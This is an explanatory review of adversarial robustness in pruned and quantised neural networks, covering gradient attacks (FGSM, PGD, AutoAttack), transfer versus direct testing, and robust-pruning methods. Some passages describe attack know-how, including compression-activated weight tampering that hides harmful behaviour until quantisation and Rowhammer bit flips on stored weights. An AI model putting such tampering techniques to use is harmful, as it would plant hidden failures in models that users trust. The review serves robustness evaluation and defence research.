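# Attacks on compressed neural networks, and whether robustness results for dense models carry over to them

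## What is a compressed model, and what does testing its robustness involve?

A neural network turns an input into an output by multiplying and adding numbers, most of which are weights learned in training. A large network has billions of weights, usually stored at 16 or 32 bits each, and fetching them and computing with them uses most of the energy the network needs to run. Developers therefore often run a smaller or faster copy, called a compressed model, which they make by setting some weights to zero (pruning), storing weights in fewer bits (quantisation), or both. The original network, with all its weights at full precision, is called the dense model.

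Developers normally check that the compressed copy is about as accurate as the original on ordinary test data. This check does not measure whether the copy is as resistant as the original to deliberate attempts to make it fail.

### Pruning and quantisation

Piras, Biggio and colleagues (2024) describe pruning as a mask in *Adversarial Pruning*. If θ is the list of weights and m is a list of the same length containing only zeros and ones, the pruned network computes with θ ⊙ m, where ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. This removes the weights multiplied by zero and leaves the rest unchanged. If k of N weights remain, the sparsity is 1 − k/N. Finding the best mask means searching over combinations of weights, which ordinary training cannot do directly, so many methods use simple rules, the simplest being to remove the weights closest to zero. A common next step is to train the remaining weights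 a little longer to recover lost accuracy. This changes their values, so the compressed model is no longer just the dense model with some weights removed.

Unstructured pruning removes individual weights anywhere in the network, while structured pruning removes whole neurons or filters (a filter is a small block of weights that an image network slides across the picture). Unstructured pruning preserves accuracy better, but hardware can run structurally pruned networks more efficiently. *Accelerating Sparse Deep Neural Networks* (Mishra, Albericio Latorre and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the chip-maker NVIDIA, cites a case where pruning cut the number of weights nearly thirteenfold with no loss of accuracy. It adds that such scattered zeros bring little or no speedup, and sometimes slow a network down, even when 95% of the weights are zero. Structured pruning can make ResNet-50, a standard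 image classifier, run twice as fast, with a loss of close to 1.5% in accuracy.

Their compromise is 2:4 sparsity, in which at least two of every four consecutive weights are zero. For example, zeroing the two weights smallest in magnitude turns (0.9, −0.1, 0.3, −0.7) into (0.9, 0, 0, −0.7). The chip stores the other two weights, along with two bits for each to record its position. With 16-bit weights, this takes 36 bits per group instead of 64. The chip then skips the multiplications by zero, which gives a nearly twofold speed-up according to *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025).

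Quantisation keeps every weight but rounds it to a multiple of some step size s:

ŵ = s · clip(round(w / s))

With a step of 0.1, a weight of 0.37 is 3.7 steps from zero. The nearest whole number is 4, so the compressed model stores the integer 4 and computes with 0.4. The error is 0.03, and rounding error is never more than half a step, here 0.05. The "clip" in the formula is a second source of error. Four bits can hold only sixteen integers, say −8 to 7, so the largest available value is 0.7, and a weight of 0.95 is off by 0.25. A larger step would cover a wider range but round more coarsely. *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (Nagel, Amjad and colleagues, 2021) describes how practitioners balance the two errors, sometimes by using a separate step for each channel or small group of weights. Many schemes also round the activations, the intermediate values that pass from layer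 to layer. According to the white paper, going from 32 bits to 8 cuts memory by a factor of 4 and the computation for matrix multiplication by a factor of 16.

Rounding also matters for security. Every weight between 0.35 and 0.45 becomes 0.4, so many different dense models share one compressed copy. Raising a weight from 0.34 to 0.36 barely changes the dense model but moves the compressed weight a full step, from 0.3 to 0.4.

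Post-training quantisation rounds the values in a finished network, using little or no further data. Nagel and colleagues find this enough, in most cases, for 8-bit networks with nearly the original accuracy. For fewer bits, developers may use quantisation-aware training, which includes the rounding during training so that the network learns weights that still work after it. But training needs gradients (how much the error would change if a value changed a little), and a rounding function is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient there is zero. The usual solution, which *Neural Network Quantization with AI Model Efficiency Toolkit (AIMET)* (2022) also describes, is a "straight-through" estimate, which applies the rounding when computing the network's output but ignores it when computing gradients. Attackers also need gradients, so they face the same problem.

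### How an attack on the input works

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change allowed. For images, testers usually cap either the change to any single pixel (the L∞ norm) or the straight-line distance between the original and changed images (the L2 norm). Text has no equally natural measure of distance. For language models, the usual concern is a prompt that gets the model to answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse.

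*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a simple account of why tiny changes are enough to fool a model. Suppose a model multiplies 1,000 inputs by 1,000 weights of average size 0.1 and adds up the results. If every input shifts by 0.01, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the total moves by 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1, though no single input has changed noticeably. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out.

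Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues guessed that they are close enough to it for the same trick to work, and built the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) on that guess:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here L is the loss, a measure of how wrong the model with weights θ is about input x when the true label is y. Its gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which changing each pixel increases the loss, and the attacker moves every pixel by the full budget in that direction. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, an attack with a budget of 0.25 on pixel values between 0 and 1 raised the error rate of one simple classifier to 99.9%.

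FGSM takes one big step and trusts that the gradient at the start is still a good guide at the end. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and looks again after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

α is a small step size, and Π is the projection, which moves the result back to the nearest permitted point whenever a step leaves the permitted region around the original input. With an L∞ budget, this means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and kept reaching similar losses, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

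Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs a model still classifies correctly under attack. It is only an upper limit on the model's robustness, because a weak attack can miss adversarial examples that a stronger one would find. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many overestimates of robustness to the fixed step size of projected gradient descent (PGD) and to the loss it usually maximises. In one published model, the class scores were so large that nearly every gradient was exactly zero, so PGD failed. Dividing all the scores by a constant made the attack work, even though this cannot change any of the model's decisions. PGD's failure here is an example of gradient masking, in which attacks fail because the gradients are useless, although adversarial examples exist.

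Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that moves an input across the model's decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and works only by querying the model. The tester counts an input as safe only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from papers that had proposed defences. In nearly every case they measured a lower robust accuracy than the paper had reported, and for 13 models it was more than 10% lower. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences.

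The main defence that has survived such tests is adversarial training. In place of ordinary examples, the network trains on the worst versions of them that an attacker can find within the budget:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In practice, PGD searches for the inner maximum, over the change δ, and normal training searches for the outer minimum. Mądry and colleagues also found that a network needs considerably more capacity to resist strong attacks than to classify ordinary images. This is some reason to worry about pruning, which removes capacity, but it does not show that a network still needs all of that capacity after training.

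### What the attacker may alter

All of this assumes that the attacker controls the input but does not alter the network. There are two other kinds of attack, and compression is relevant to both.

An attacker may tamper with the weights before releasing a model. Rounding allows one form of this tampering, the compression-activated attack, in which the published dense model behaves well and the harmful behaviour appears only after a user compresses it. This could work because a change too small to matter in the dense model, such as the one from 0.34 to 0.36, becomes a full rounding step in the compressed model.

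The attacker may instead alter the stored bits once the model is in a machine's memory. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLMs in the Wild*, point to Rowhammer, a technique that uses electrical disturbance between neighbouring memory cells to flip a bit without permission to write to it. The integer 4 from the earlier example is 0100 in four-bit binary. Flipping the first bit gives −4 in the usual code for signed numbers, so the weight changes from 0.4 to −0.4. Huang and colleagues contrast this with a 32-bit weight, where a flip among the digits after the point barely changes the value. The contrast slightly overstates the safety of 32-bit weights, because they also contain exponent bits, and flipping one of those can change the value enormously.

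### Transfer, direct and differential attacks

The outcome of an attack on the input depends heavily on which model the attacker uses to compute the change. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the change on one model, here the dense one, and tests it on the compressed copy. In a direct attack, the attacker computes it on the compressed model itself. In a differential attack, the attacker uses both models to search for a change that makes the compressed one fail while the dense one still gets the input right.

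A toy example with two input numbers, a and b, shows the difference. The dense model computes 0.6a + 0.8b and answers "yes" if the total is positive. Pruning removes the smaller weight, so the compressed model computes only 0.8b. Both models correctly answer "yes" for the input (1, 1), and an attack may move that input by up to 1.1 in straight-line distance.

| Input | Dense total | Compressed total |
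|---|---|---|
| Original (1, 1) | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| After the best attack on the dense model (0.34, 0.12) | 0.30 | 0.096 |
| After the best attack on the compressed model (1, −0.1) | 0.52 | −0.08 |

The best attack on the dense model fails, because that model's boundary is 1.4 away. The same change also fails on the compressed model. A direct attack on the compressed model succeeds, because its boundary is only 1.0 away, in a direction that the dense model gives no reason to favour. The dense model is still correct at that point, so a differential attack would look for the same point. A tester who tried only the transferred attack would wrongly report that both models are robust at this input. The numbers are contrived, and the example shows only that this can happen.

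A failed transfer attack is weak evidence of robustness. Even without compression, Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network kept 64% accuracy under transfer attacks but only 46% under the strongest direct ones on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. A successful transfer attack is informative, though, and can even expose a bad direct test. Goodfellow and colleagues' adversarially trained network misclassified 17.9% of inputs under direct FGSM and 19.6% when the adversarial examples were made on a different network. The higher error rate under transfer means that the direct attack missed some adversarial examples within the budget.

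The differential attack is a narrower test than a direct attack on the compressed model. Any input it finds is an adversarial example for the compressed model, so that input would already count as a failure under a perfect direct attack. The differential attack also shows that the dense model handles the input correctly, so testing only the dense model would have missed the failure.

### The gap in earlier testing

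In *Spear* (IJCAI 2024), Yu, Chen and colleagues argue that the field had mostly skipped this. They say testers usually make adversarial inputs from the dense model, run the compressed model on them and, if the two models behave alike, treat the compressed one as equally robust. They write that earlier work on compression and robustness concentrated on "traditional attacks designed for the dense models" and mostly used small image datasets. Their attack, also called Spear, is differential.

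I̶t̶ is worth separating two things that this complaint runs together.

Replaying attack inputs made for the dense model on a compressed copy is a transfer attack, and it has the blind spot just described. Running PGD on the compressed model itself is a direct attack, and the PGD formula doesn't require a dense model. The result can still be misleading if rounding has flattened the gradients and the tester has not adjusted for that, so a quantised network may need an adaptive attack, one fitted to the particular model under test. Piras and colleagues surveyed more than 50 papers on pruning and robustness, 26 of which proposed new methods for keeping a pruned network robust, and judged that the evaluations often fell below current standards.

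The question has become more practical as compressed models have become more common. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, traced downloads from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, and found that quantised models rose from 3.8% of downloads in 2024 to 12.2% in 2025 (through August). Three organisations that mainly repackage other developers' models, often by quantising them, accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, examined 66,909 Hugging Face models as of February 2026. Among the 10% with the most likes, 14.7% were quantised, compared with 31.1% of the bottom 80%. They suggest that quantised files are often working copies of well-known models, which people download without clicking "like".

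*Transformers now runs llama.cpp quants* (Sun, 2026) announced that, as of September 2026, Hugging Face's main software library can efficiently run GGUF files, a common format for quantised models, on a laptop. Unsloth, a company that publishes quantised versions of open models, counted over 5.1 million downloads of its Qwen3.8 files in five days. The figure is the company's own, but it suggests that quantised models are widely used. Unsloth makes these files by post-training quantisation alone.

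Some open models also reduce computation through sparse activation. In a mixture-of-experts model, each input uses only a few of the network's many blocks of weights. The choice of blocks changes with the input and no weights are deleted, so this differs from pruning. Longpre and colleagues put such models at only 1.6% of downloads in 2025, up about sevenfold, and half of all downloads in their count were of models with 406 million weights or fewer. Mixture-of-experts models can also be stored at lower precision. Unsloth's *Qwen4 35B-A3B*, a guide to running that model at home, covers a network with 35 billion weights, of which 3 billion are active at a time, in versions from 8 bits down to 1. At 16 bits the weights would fill about 70 GB, while the 3-bit version needs about 18 GB of memory, with a lookup table left on disk. A robustness score for the original would have been measured on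 different weights from the ones that users of the 3-bit version run.

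## Do inputs crafted against a dense model also fool its compressed copy?

Inputs crafted against a dense model usually fool its compressed copy too, as long as the compression was mild enough to leave ordinary accuracy intact. Developers often publish a dense model and put a compressed copy of it in a phone or a camera. An attacker who cannot get inside the device can download the dense model, compute adversarial examples on it and hope that they also work on the compressed copy. Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *To Compress or Not to Compress* that an attacker could also do the reverse, by buying a cheap device, working out attacks on the compressed network inside it, and using them against the full model that the company keeps to itself.

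### Early results that seemed to conflict

Zhao and colleagues tested whether attacks transfer from dense to compressed models and from compressed to dense, using two small image classifiers, one for handwritten digits and one for CIFAR-10 photographs. They compressed the networks by either pruning individual weights or storing weights and activations in fewer bits, then retrained them at length. They attacked the networks with two iterative versions of the fast gradient method and with DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that moves an input across the decision boundary.

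Most of the attacks transferred. Moderate pruning and quantisation above 8 bits made little difference. Transfer weakened somewhat at 4 bits, which Zhao and colleagues attributed more to clipping than to coarse rounding. When many large weights are clipped to the same maximum value, the relative importance of the network's inputs changes, so an attack designed for either the dense or the compressed network works less well on the other. Examples computed on extremely sparse networks stopped working on the dense model, but those networks had also lost much of their ordinary accuracy, so few people would deploy them.

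Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre reported very poor transfer between full-precision networks and networks of one to four bits in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (2019). They gave two explanations that later papers often repeat, quantisation shift and gradient misalignment. In quantisation shift, an activation that the attacker has altered may round to the same value as before, which erases the change. (As with weights, rounding can also enlarge a small change to a full step.) In gradient misalignment, the direction that does most harm to the dense model is no longer the one that does most harm to the quantised model.

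Matachana, Co and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness and Transferability of Universal Attacks on Compressed Models*, used a different kind of attack, the universal perturbation, which is a single pattern that makes a network misclassify many different images when added to them. They worked with ResNet-18, a mid-sized image classifier, and let the pattern change each pixel by at most 10 brightness levels out of 255. They tried two pruning methods. Patterns computed on networks pruned after training did about as much damage to the dense model as patterns computed on the dense model itself. Patterns from a network pruned during training did about half as much. They describe transfer between pruned and full models as "limited" in their abstract, but this is true only for pruning during training.

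In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Compressed Deep Learning Models*, Vora, Patwari and colleagues (2023) found that pruning hardly changed how well the attacks worked. They removed 10% to 50% of the filters from four standard image classifiers, fine-tuned the pruned copies, and tested them with seven attacks computed on the dense originals. On CIFAR-10, PGD left the dense ResNet-50 with 7.8% accuracy and one set of its pruned copies with 7.1% to 8.3%. There were exceptions, such as a lightly pruned MobileNet that kept 18.3% accuracy, against 7.4% for the original, when the filters to remove were chosen another way.

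Vora and colleagues conclude that pruning "does not undermine adversarial robustness". The pruned copies did poorly against PGD, but the dense model's accuracy was already only 7.8%, so it had little room to fall. The same pruned copies kept 60% to 73% accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for very small changes. This is little evidence that they are robust, because nobody ran the attack on them directly.

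### What could explain the disagreement

Transfer probably depends partly on how much the compressed network still has in common with the dense one. As a control, Zhao and colleagues trained two uncompressed networks of the same design from different random starting weights and tried DeepFool examples from one on the other. Only 7% transferred for the digit classifier and 60% for the CIFAR-10 classifier, so sharing an architecture and training data does not guarantee transfer.

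This fits what Matachana and colleagues saw. Pruning after training keeps most of what the dense model learned, while a network pruned during training learns its features under different conditions. The amount of pruning does not obviously explain the result, because attacks transferred badly to the network pruned during training, which lost 10% of the filters in each layer, and well to the one pruned after training, which lost 30% of a single block. Lost accuracy explains only part of the difference. On CIFAR-10 the network pruned during training was much less accurate than the dense one (79.5% against 94.0%), but on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the two were nearly equally accurate and transfer was still weaker.

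The choice of attack can matter even more. In *David and Goliath*, Costa and Pinto (2024) computed attacks on a small dense classifier and tried them on 8-bit and 16-bit copies made for microcontrollers. The 8-bit copy correctly classified 87.5% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images.

| Attack computed on the dense model | Dense accuracy under attack | 8-bit accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 6.6% | 78.4% |
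| Carlini–Wagner, L2 version | 0.0% | 75.7% |
| Carlini–Wagner, L∞ version | 0.0% | 5.6% |
| AutoAttack | 7.1% | 9.8% |

This copy would have seemed robust to a tester who used only DeepFool and defenceless to one who used only AutoAttack. DeepFool and the L2 version of Carlini–Wagner look for the smallest change, measured in straight-line distance, that fools the dense model, so their examples tend to lie just past its boundary. Suppose that boundary is 1.00 away from an image and the compressed model's is 1.05 away in the same direction. An attack that stops at 1.01 fools only the dense model, while one that continues to 2 fools both. Consistent with this, the two attacks that transferred badly made changes averaging 0.08 in straight-line distance, while the other two averaged 0.26 and 0.17.

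Studies also differ in how large a change they allow and how they describe the results. In *Quantization Aware Attack*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023) allowed a fairly large change, 16/255 per pixel, on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Examples computed on a 32-bit ResNet-18 fooled its 8-bit version 99.0% of the time and its 2-bit version 85.4% of the time. Yang and colleagues take this as confirmation of the earlier finding that examples transfer poorly within one architecture. The success rate does fall, but an attack that works 85.4% of the time is still a problem for the owner of the 2-bit model.

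They also found that using a source model with fewer bits could help an attacker who did not know the target's architecture. Examples from a 2-bit ResNet-34 fooled a 2-bit ResNet-18 95.3% of the time, against 80.6% for examples from a 32-bit ResNet-34. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reports a similar result for language models. Attacks computed on a moderately pruned model sometimes transferred better than attacks computed on the full one, though heavy pruning weakened them.

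### A network that resists only transferred attacks

O'Brien Weiss, Alves and Kundu (2022), in *Hardening DNNs against Transfer Attacks during Network Compression using Greedy Adversarial Pruning*, produced networks on which a transfer test gives a badly misleading answer. Ordinary pruning removes the weights that seem to matter least. Greedy adversarial pruning removes the weights that seem to do most to make the network misclassify adversarial examples. It starts by running PGD on the dense network, and then gives each weight θₙ a score:

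s(θₙ) = −Σ ∂L(θ, x_adv, y) / ∂θₙ

The sum runs over the adversarial examples x_adv with their true labels y, and L is the loss. Pruning removes the weights with the lowest scores, which are those where a small increase would most raise the loss on adversarial examples. Fine-tuning then recovers accuracy on ordinary inputs.

The rule is rough. Setting a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 2 to zero should lower the loss by about 1. If the weight is −0.5 with the same gradient, setting it to zero should increase the loss by about 1 because the weight goes up, but the rule still removes it.

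O'Brien Weiss and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples crafted against four dense CIFAR-10 classifiers also fooled pruned copies with 2 to 32 times fewer weights. When they chose which weights to prune by ranking them across the whole network, the copies classified the transferred examples almost as well as clean images at every level of compression. Ranking within each layer mostly produced networks that failed to learn the task. When they attacked the pruned networks directly with PGD, none of the pruning methods they tested, including their own, preserved enough accuracy to count as a defence. They conclude that greedy adversarial pruning "changes, but does not eliminate, the space of adversarial examples".

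The high score against transferred examples partly measures success on attacks that were already available to the pruning method, since those examples and the ones that guided the pruning both came from training images. Random pruning also did well against transferred examples at low compression, so this kind of resistance apparently doesn't require a careful choice of weights. Disturbing the network and retraining it can be enough to move the decision boundary away from points that an attacker prepared in advance, while leaving other adversarial examples just as close to it.

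### What a transfer test can show

If an adversarial example fools the compressed model, that model has a weakness, whichever network the attacker used to find the example. A failed transfer is little evidence that the compressed model is robust, as the toy example with two input numbers showed.

Comparisons with the dense model also often set a direct attack on that model beside a transferred attack on the compressed one, which favours the compressed model. In a control by Zhao and colleagues, DeepFool examples crafted on one digit classifier fooled its separately trained twin only 7% of the time. If the failure of transferred attacks were enough to call a model robust, the twin would count as far more robust than the original. If the examples were instead crafted on the twin and transferred to the original, the original might well appear to be the more robust one.

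A direct attack on a compressed model can also fail even though the model is not robust. When Costa and Pinto ran the gradient-free Square Attack directly on their 8-bit CIFAR-10 classifier, its accuracy was still 82.3%, but inputs crafted with the same attack on the dense model reduced it to 29.9%. Direct universal attacks fooled Matachana and colleagues' quantised CIFAR-10 networks 54% to 63% of the time, while patterns crafted on the dense model fooled them at least 67% of the time, probably because of gradient masking. In Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues' *Breaking TinyML* (2026), attacks computed on a stand-in network cut an 8-bit classifier's accuracy from 85.3% to 38.0%, a loss of 47.3 points. The strongest attack that queried the quantised model for its confidence scores lowered accuracy by only 19.7 points.

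It makes sense to test a compressed model with both transferred and direct attacks, and to count an input as safe only if it survives both. If a transferred attack succeeds on 40 of 100 images and a direct attack succeeds on 50, with 20 images in common, the separate tests give robust accuracies of 60% and 50%. Together the attacks succeed on 70 images, so true robust accuracy is at most 30%.

Transfer results still measure the compressed model's robustness in a narrower case, where the attacker has only the dense model. Greedy adversarial pruning may help in that case, as long as the attacker doesn't obtain the pruned weights.

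### Adversarial patches

The attacks described so far spread small changes over the whole image. An adversarial patch changes only a small area, but by any amount, as a sticker on a road sign would. Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2025), in *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses*, crafted patches against 32-bit networks and tested them on versions quantized to 8, 5, 4 and 2 bits. They argue that rounding should matter less for patches, because a strong, concentrated pattern still dominates what the network detects.

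Only some of the paper's results support its headline claim that patches succeed more than 70% of the time even at 2 bits. A patch made on a 32-bit ResNet-20 fooled a different network, ResNet-56, 84.2% of the time at 32 bits, 79.6% at 8, 77.7% at 4 and 75.2% at 2. But on ImageNet, success against ResNet-34 fell from between 97% and 99% at 32 bits to between 50% and 56% at 2 bits. Against a CIFAR-10 classifier, the success rate of one type of patch fell from 95.7% to 48.9%. Quantisation weakens many of these attacks, but a patch that works half the time is still a serious problem.

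The proposed defence, QADT-R, trains the network on patches generated under simulated rounding. It also randomly changes the number of bits between training steps and adds noise to the gradients to make patches harder for an attacker to optimise. On a 2-bit CIFAR-10 network, patches succeeded 19.3% of the time with QADT-R, compared with 39.7% after ordinary training on patches and 76.4% with an earlier defence based on random precision. For types of patch not seen in training, the figures were 21.0%, 65.3% and 76.3%.

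These improvements are large, but their size is uncertain. When Guesmi and colleagues removed the parts of the defence one at a time, they listed 31.3% for the complete version at 2 bits on CIFAR-10. The defence lowered ordinary accuracy on that dataset by 3 to 4 points at 8 bits and below, more than the 2 points they claim. Because one part of the defence is meant to disrupt the attacker's optimisation, the most important test is an adaptive attack on the defended network.

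### Measuring transfer separately

Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *AERIAL*, measured direct robustness and transfer side by side. Their networks read electrical signals from the scalp and guess which of four movements a person is imagining. To compare the two kinds of attack, they define transfer efficiency:

TE = (A_clean − A_transfer) / (A_clean − A_direct)

The A's are the target model's accuracies on unaltered inputs, under the transferred attack, and under the direct attack. A value of 1 means that the transferred attack lowers accuracy as much as the direct one. A value well above 1, such as the value of about 11 from Costa and Pinto's Square Attack figures, means that something is wrong with the direct attack.

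For EEGNet, one of the two designs tested, attacks crafted on the dense model had an efficiency of 0.963 on a copy with half its weights pruned and 0.994 on an 8-bit copy. Attacks crafted on those copies had efficiencies of 0.928 and 0.997 on the dense model. The dense model's gradient was also closer to the 8-bit copy's than to the pruned copy's, with cosine similarities of 0.998 and 0.921 (1 means the gradients point the same way). Pruning weakened transfer for all nine people in the dataset, but the effect was small. An efficiency of 0.963 means that the transferred attack left the pruned copy only about 1.3 percentage points more accurate than the direct attack did.

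Under direct PGD, the dense, half-pruned and 8-bit versions of EEGNet all scored between 22% and 24%. Guessing among the four possible answers would give 25%, so these scores had little room to differ. The results for the other design, ShallowConvNet, are more informative because its accuracy stayed well above chance. Its dense, half-pruned and 8-bit versions scored 42.4%, 42.1% and 42.1%, so the pruned copy was no harder to attack directly than the dense model. Inputs crafted against the dense model worked a little less well on the pruned copy, with an efficiency of 0.897.

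## Do pruned networks keep their robustness when they are attacked directly?

Whether a pruned network keeps its robustness depends on how robust it was before pruning. An ordinary network has very little robustness to lose, and several papers report that moderate pruning adds some. For adversarially trained networks, the best methods can remove 90% of the weights while lowering robust accuracy by only zero to four points on small images, but the one test on ImageNet found much larger losses. All of these results come from attacks made directly on the pruned network, so the robustness they show can't be explained by attacks failing to transfer from another model, but it could still be explained by weak attacks.

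### Pruning an ordinary network

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, pruned two classifiers of handwritten digits and two of CIFAR-10 photographs. They repeatedly removed the weights closest to zero, retrained the network and attacked the result. They measured accuracy under FGSM and the average distance that DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack had to move an image before the network misclassified it. Both measures improved as the networks became sparser, up to a point, and then got worse. The distance sometimes dropped sharply before ordinary accuracy did, so a developer who checked only ordinary accuracy would have missed the loss of robustness.

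They also tested two much sparser digit classifiers that were already available online. LeNet-5, with 99.07% of its weights removed, had 67.9% accuracy under FGSM, against 78.9% for the dense version, and its average DeepFool distance was 1.74, against 2.72. LeNet-300-100, at 98.21% sparsity, did better than its dense version under FGSM (38.2% against 26.6%) but worse on DeepFool distance (1.11 against 1.39). Both results can be true because FGSM limits the change to each pixel, while DeepFool measures straight-line distance. But a tester using only one of the two attacks would have reached the wrong general conclusion about LeNet-300-100.

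Merkle, Samsinger and Schöttle (2021), in *Pruning in the Face of Adversaries*, objected that Guo and colleagues had tried only one attack budget and one pruning rule. Their study covers four architectures, nine pruning methods and up to 64-fold compression. They attacked each pruned network directly with three attacks, each at four budgets. One attack limits the number of changed pixels, another the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, and the third the change to any one pixel. They found "sweet spots" where pruning gave a good combination of size and robustness, and concluded that pruning need not make a network less robust.

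At high compression, the type of pruning greatly affects accuracy even without an attack. In one study, a ResNet-18 kept 82.4% ordinary accuracy after 64-fold pruning of individual weights, down from 85.6%. Removing whole filters at the same nominal rate reduced it to 37.9%.

Merkle and colleagues used only gradient-based attacks because they considered gradient masking not to be an issue for pruning. This is plausible, since deleting weights does not flatten gradients the way rounding does. But they retrained the networks after each round of pruning, and retraining could produce very large class scores, which were enough to make PGD fail in Croce and Hein's example.

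A recent paper reports a much bigger advantage for sparse networks. Sazdar, Tavassolipour and Hosseini (2026), in *Domain-Aware Pruning*, designed their method, DAP, to help a network recognise objects in a style of image that it has not seen in training, such as cartoons after training on photographs, paintings and sketches. DAP compares the directions in which the different training styles would push each weight:

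S = −average over pairs of styles of [ sign(gₘ) · sign(gₙ) ]

Here gₘ and gₙ are the weight's gradients for two styles. With three styles, if all the gradients have the same sign, every pair agrees and S is −1, which favours keeping the weight. If one gradient has the opposite sign to the other two, one pair agrees and two disagree, so S is +1/3, which favours removing the weight. DAP combines this score with a learned preference for keeping or removing each weight. It never changes the values of the weights it keeps, so extra training of those weights cannot explain any gain in robustness.

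Sazdar and colleagues compared a dense ResNet-50 with an 80%-sparse copy. The table shows accuracy under PGD on PACS, a collection of images in four styles.

| Budget per pixel | Dense, training styles | Sparse, training styles | Dense, unseen style | Sparse, unseen style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.0% | 96.2% | 84.4% | 85.2% |
| 0.5/255 | 81.0% | 91.4% | 61.7% | 75.9% |
| 1/255 | 65.0% | 85.0% | 46.1% | 65.0% |
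| 2/255 | 35.5% | 69.3% | 24.4% | 46.2% |
| 4/255 | 15.7% | 40.7% | 11.7% | 21.9% |
| 8/255 | 5.7% | 12.4% | 4.4% | 4.1% |

With perturbations of up to 2/255, the sparse network was nearly twice as accurate as the dense one. At 8/255, the usual limit for CIFAR-10, neither was very robust. On a second dataset, OfficeHome, the sparse network was less accurate on unaltered images from the training styles (78.3% against 82.0%) but more accurate under PGD at 2/255 (34.5% against 19.1%).

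The attacks were fairly weak, however. PGD took only 5 steps at the two smallest budgets and 10 at the others, and the paper reports no results for AutoAttack, gradient-free attacks or transferred examples. At 8/255, the dense network kept 65.1% accuracy under FGSM but only 5.7% under PGD, so a stronger attack can give a very different result, and one stronger than PGD might also close the gap at 2/255. DAP takes up to 100,000 steps to choose weights that work well on the training styles, and if this makes the network extremely confident, its gradients could become too small for PGD to use. Accuracy falls steeply as the budget grows, which suggests that PGD can generally use the gradients, but they could still be too small for some images.

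Even if the advantage is real, pruning alone is not a reliable defense at the larger budget. *An Empirical Study of the Influence of Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (Thorsteinsson, Henriksen and colleagues, 2024) tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with 80% structured sparsity. It classified 86.7% of unaltered images correctly, but none under PGD at 8/255.

### Choosing weights with robustness in mind

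An adversarially trained network has robustness that careless pruning could destroy. Many methods therefore choose the mask m by its effect on the adversarial loss:

minimise over m the average of [ maximum over permitted δ of L(θ ⊙ m, x + δ, y) ], with at most k ones in m

Ordinary training cannot search over masks directly, and Piras and colleagues describe how three well-known methods get around this.

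*Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2019) prunes networks using an optimisation technique called ADMM, and the method is now called RADMM. The algorithm keeps two versions of the weights. It trains one on adversarial examples, with a penalty for differing from the other. The second version must be sparse, so the algorithm repeatedly resets it to the nearest set of weights with enough zeros. This gradually pushes the less useful weights towards zero, and the final step deletes the smallest.

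According to Merkle and colleagues, this line of work found that robustness fell as compression increased, but that a large network, once pruned, was more robust than an unpruned network with a similar number of weights. The second comparison is probably more useful to a developer with a fixed memory limit. It also suggests that a robust network needs some of its extra capacity only during training.

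HYDRA, which Sehwag, Wang and colleagues introduced in 2020, gives each weight a separate importance score and keeps the k weights with the highest scores. During pruning it leaves the weights alone and trains only the scores:

minimise over s the adversarial loss of θ ⊙ M(s, k)

M(s, k) is the mask that keeps the k highest scores. The scores start proportional to the sizes of the weights. Suppose there is room for only one of two weights, 0.5 and −0.2. HYDRA first keeps the 0.5. If, according to the gradients, restoring the −0.2 would reduce the adversarial loss, its score rises, and it replaces the 0.5 once its score is higher. HYDRA passes gradients through this all-or-nothing choice using the same straight-through estimate as quantisation-aware training.

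RADMM and HYDRA remove the same share of weights from every layer. HARP, which Zhao and Wressnegger published in 2023, also uses importance scores but learns how much to remove from each layer. All three methods finish by fine-tuning the remaining weights on adversarial examples.

### Testing the methods under the same attack

Papers on these methods used different networks, sparsities and attacks, so their results are hard to compare. Piras and colleagues surveyed 26 methods and counted only nine that had been tested with AutoAttack, although their table marks ten. A few of the methods are older than AutoAttack. Three evaluations used PGD with fewer than 10 steps, and only HYDRA's used several budgets.

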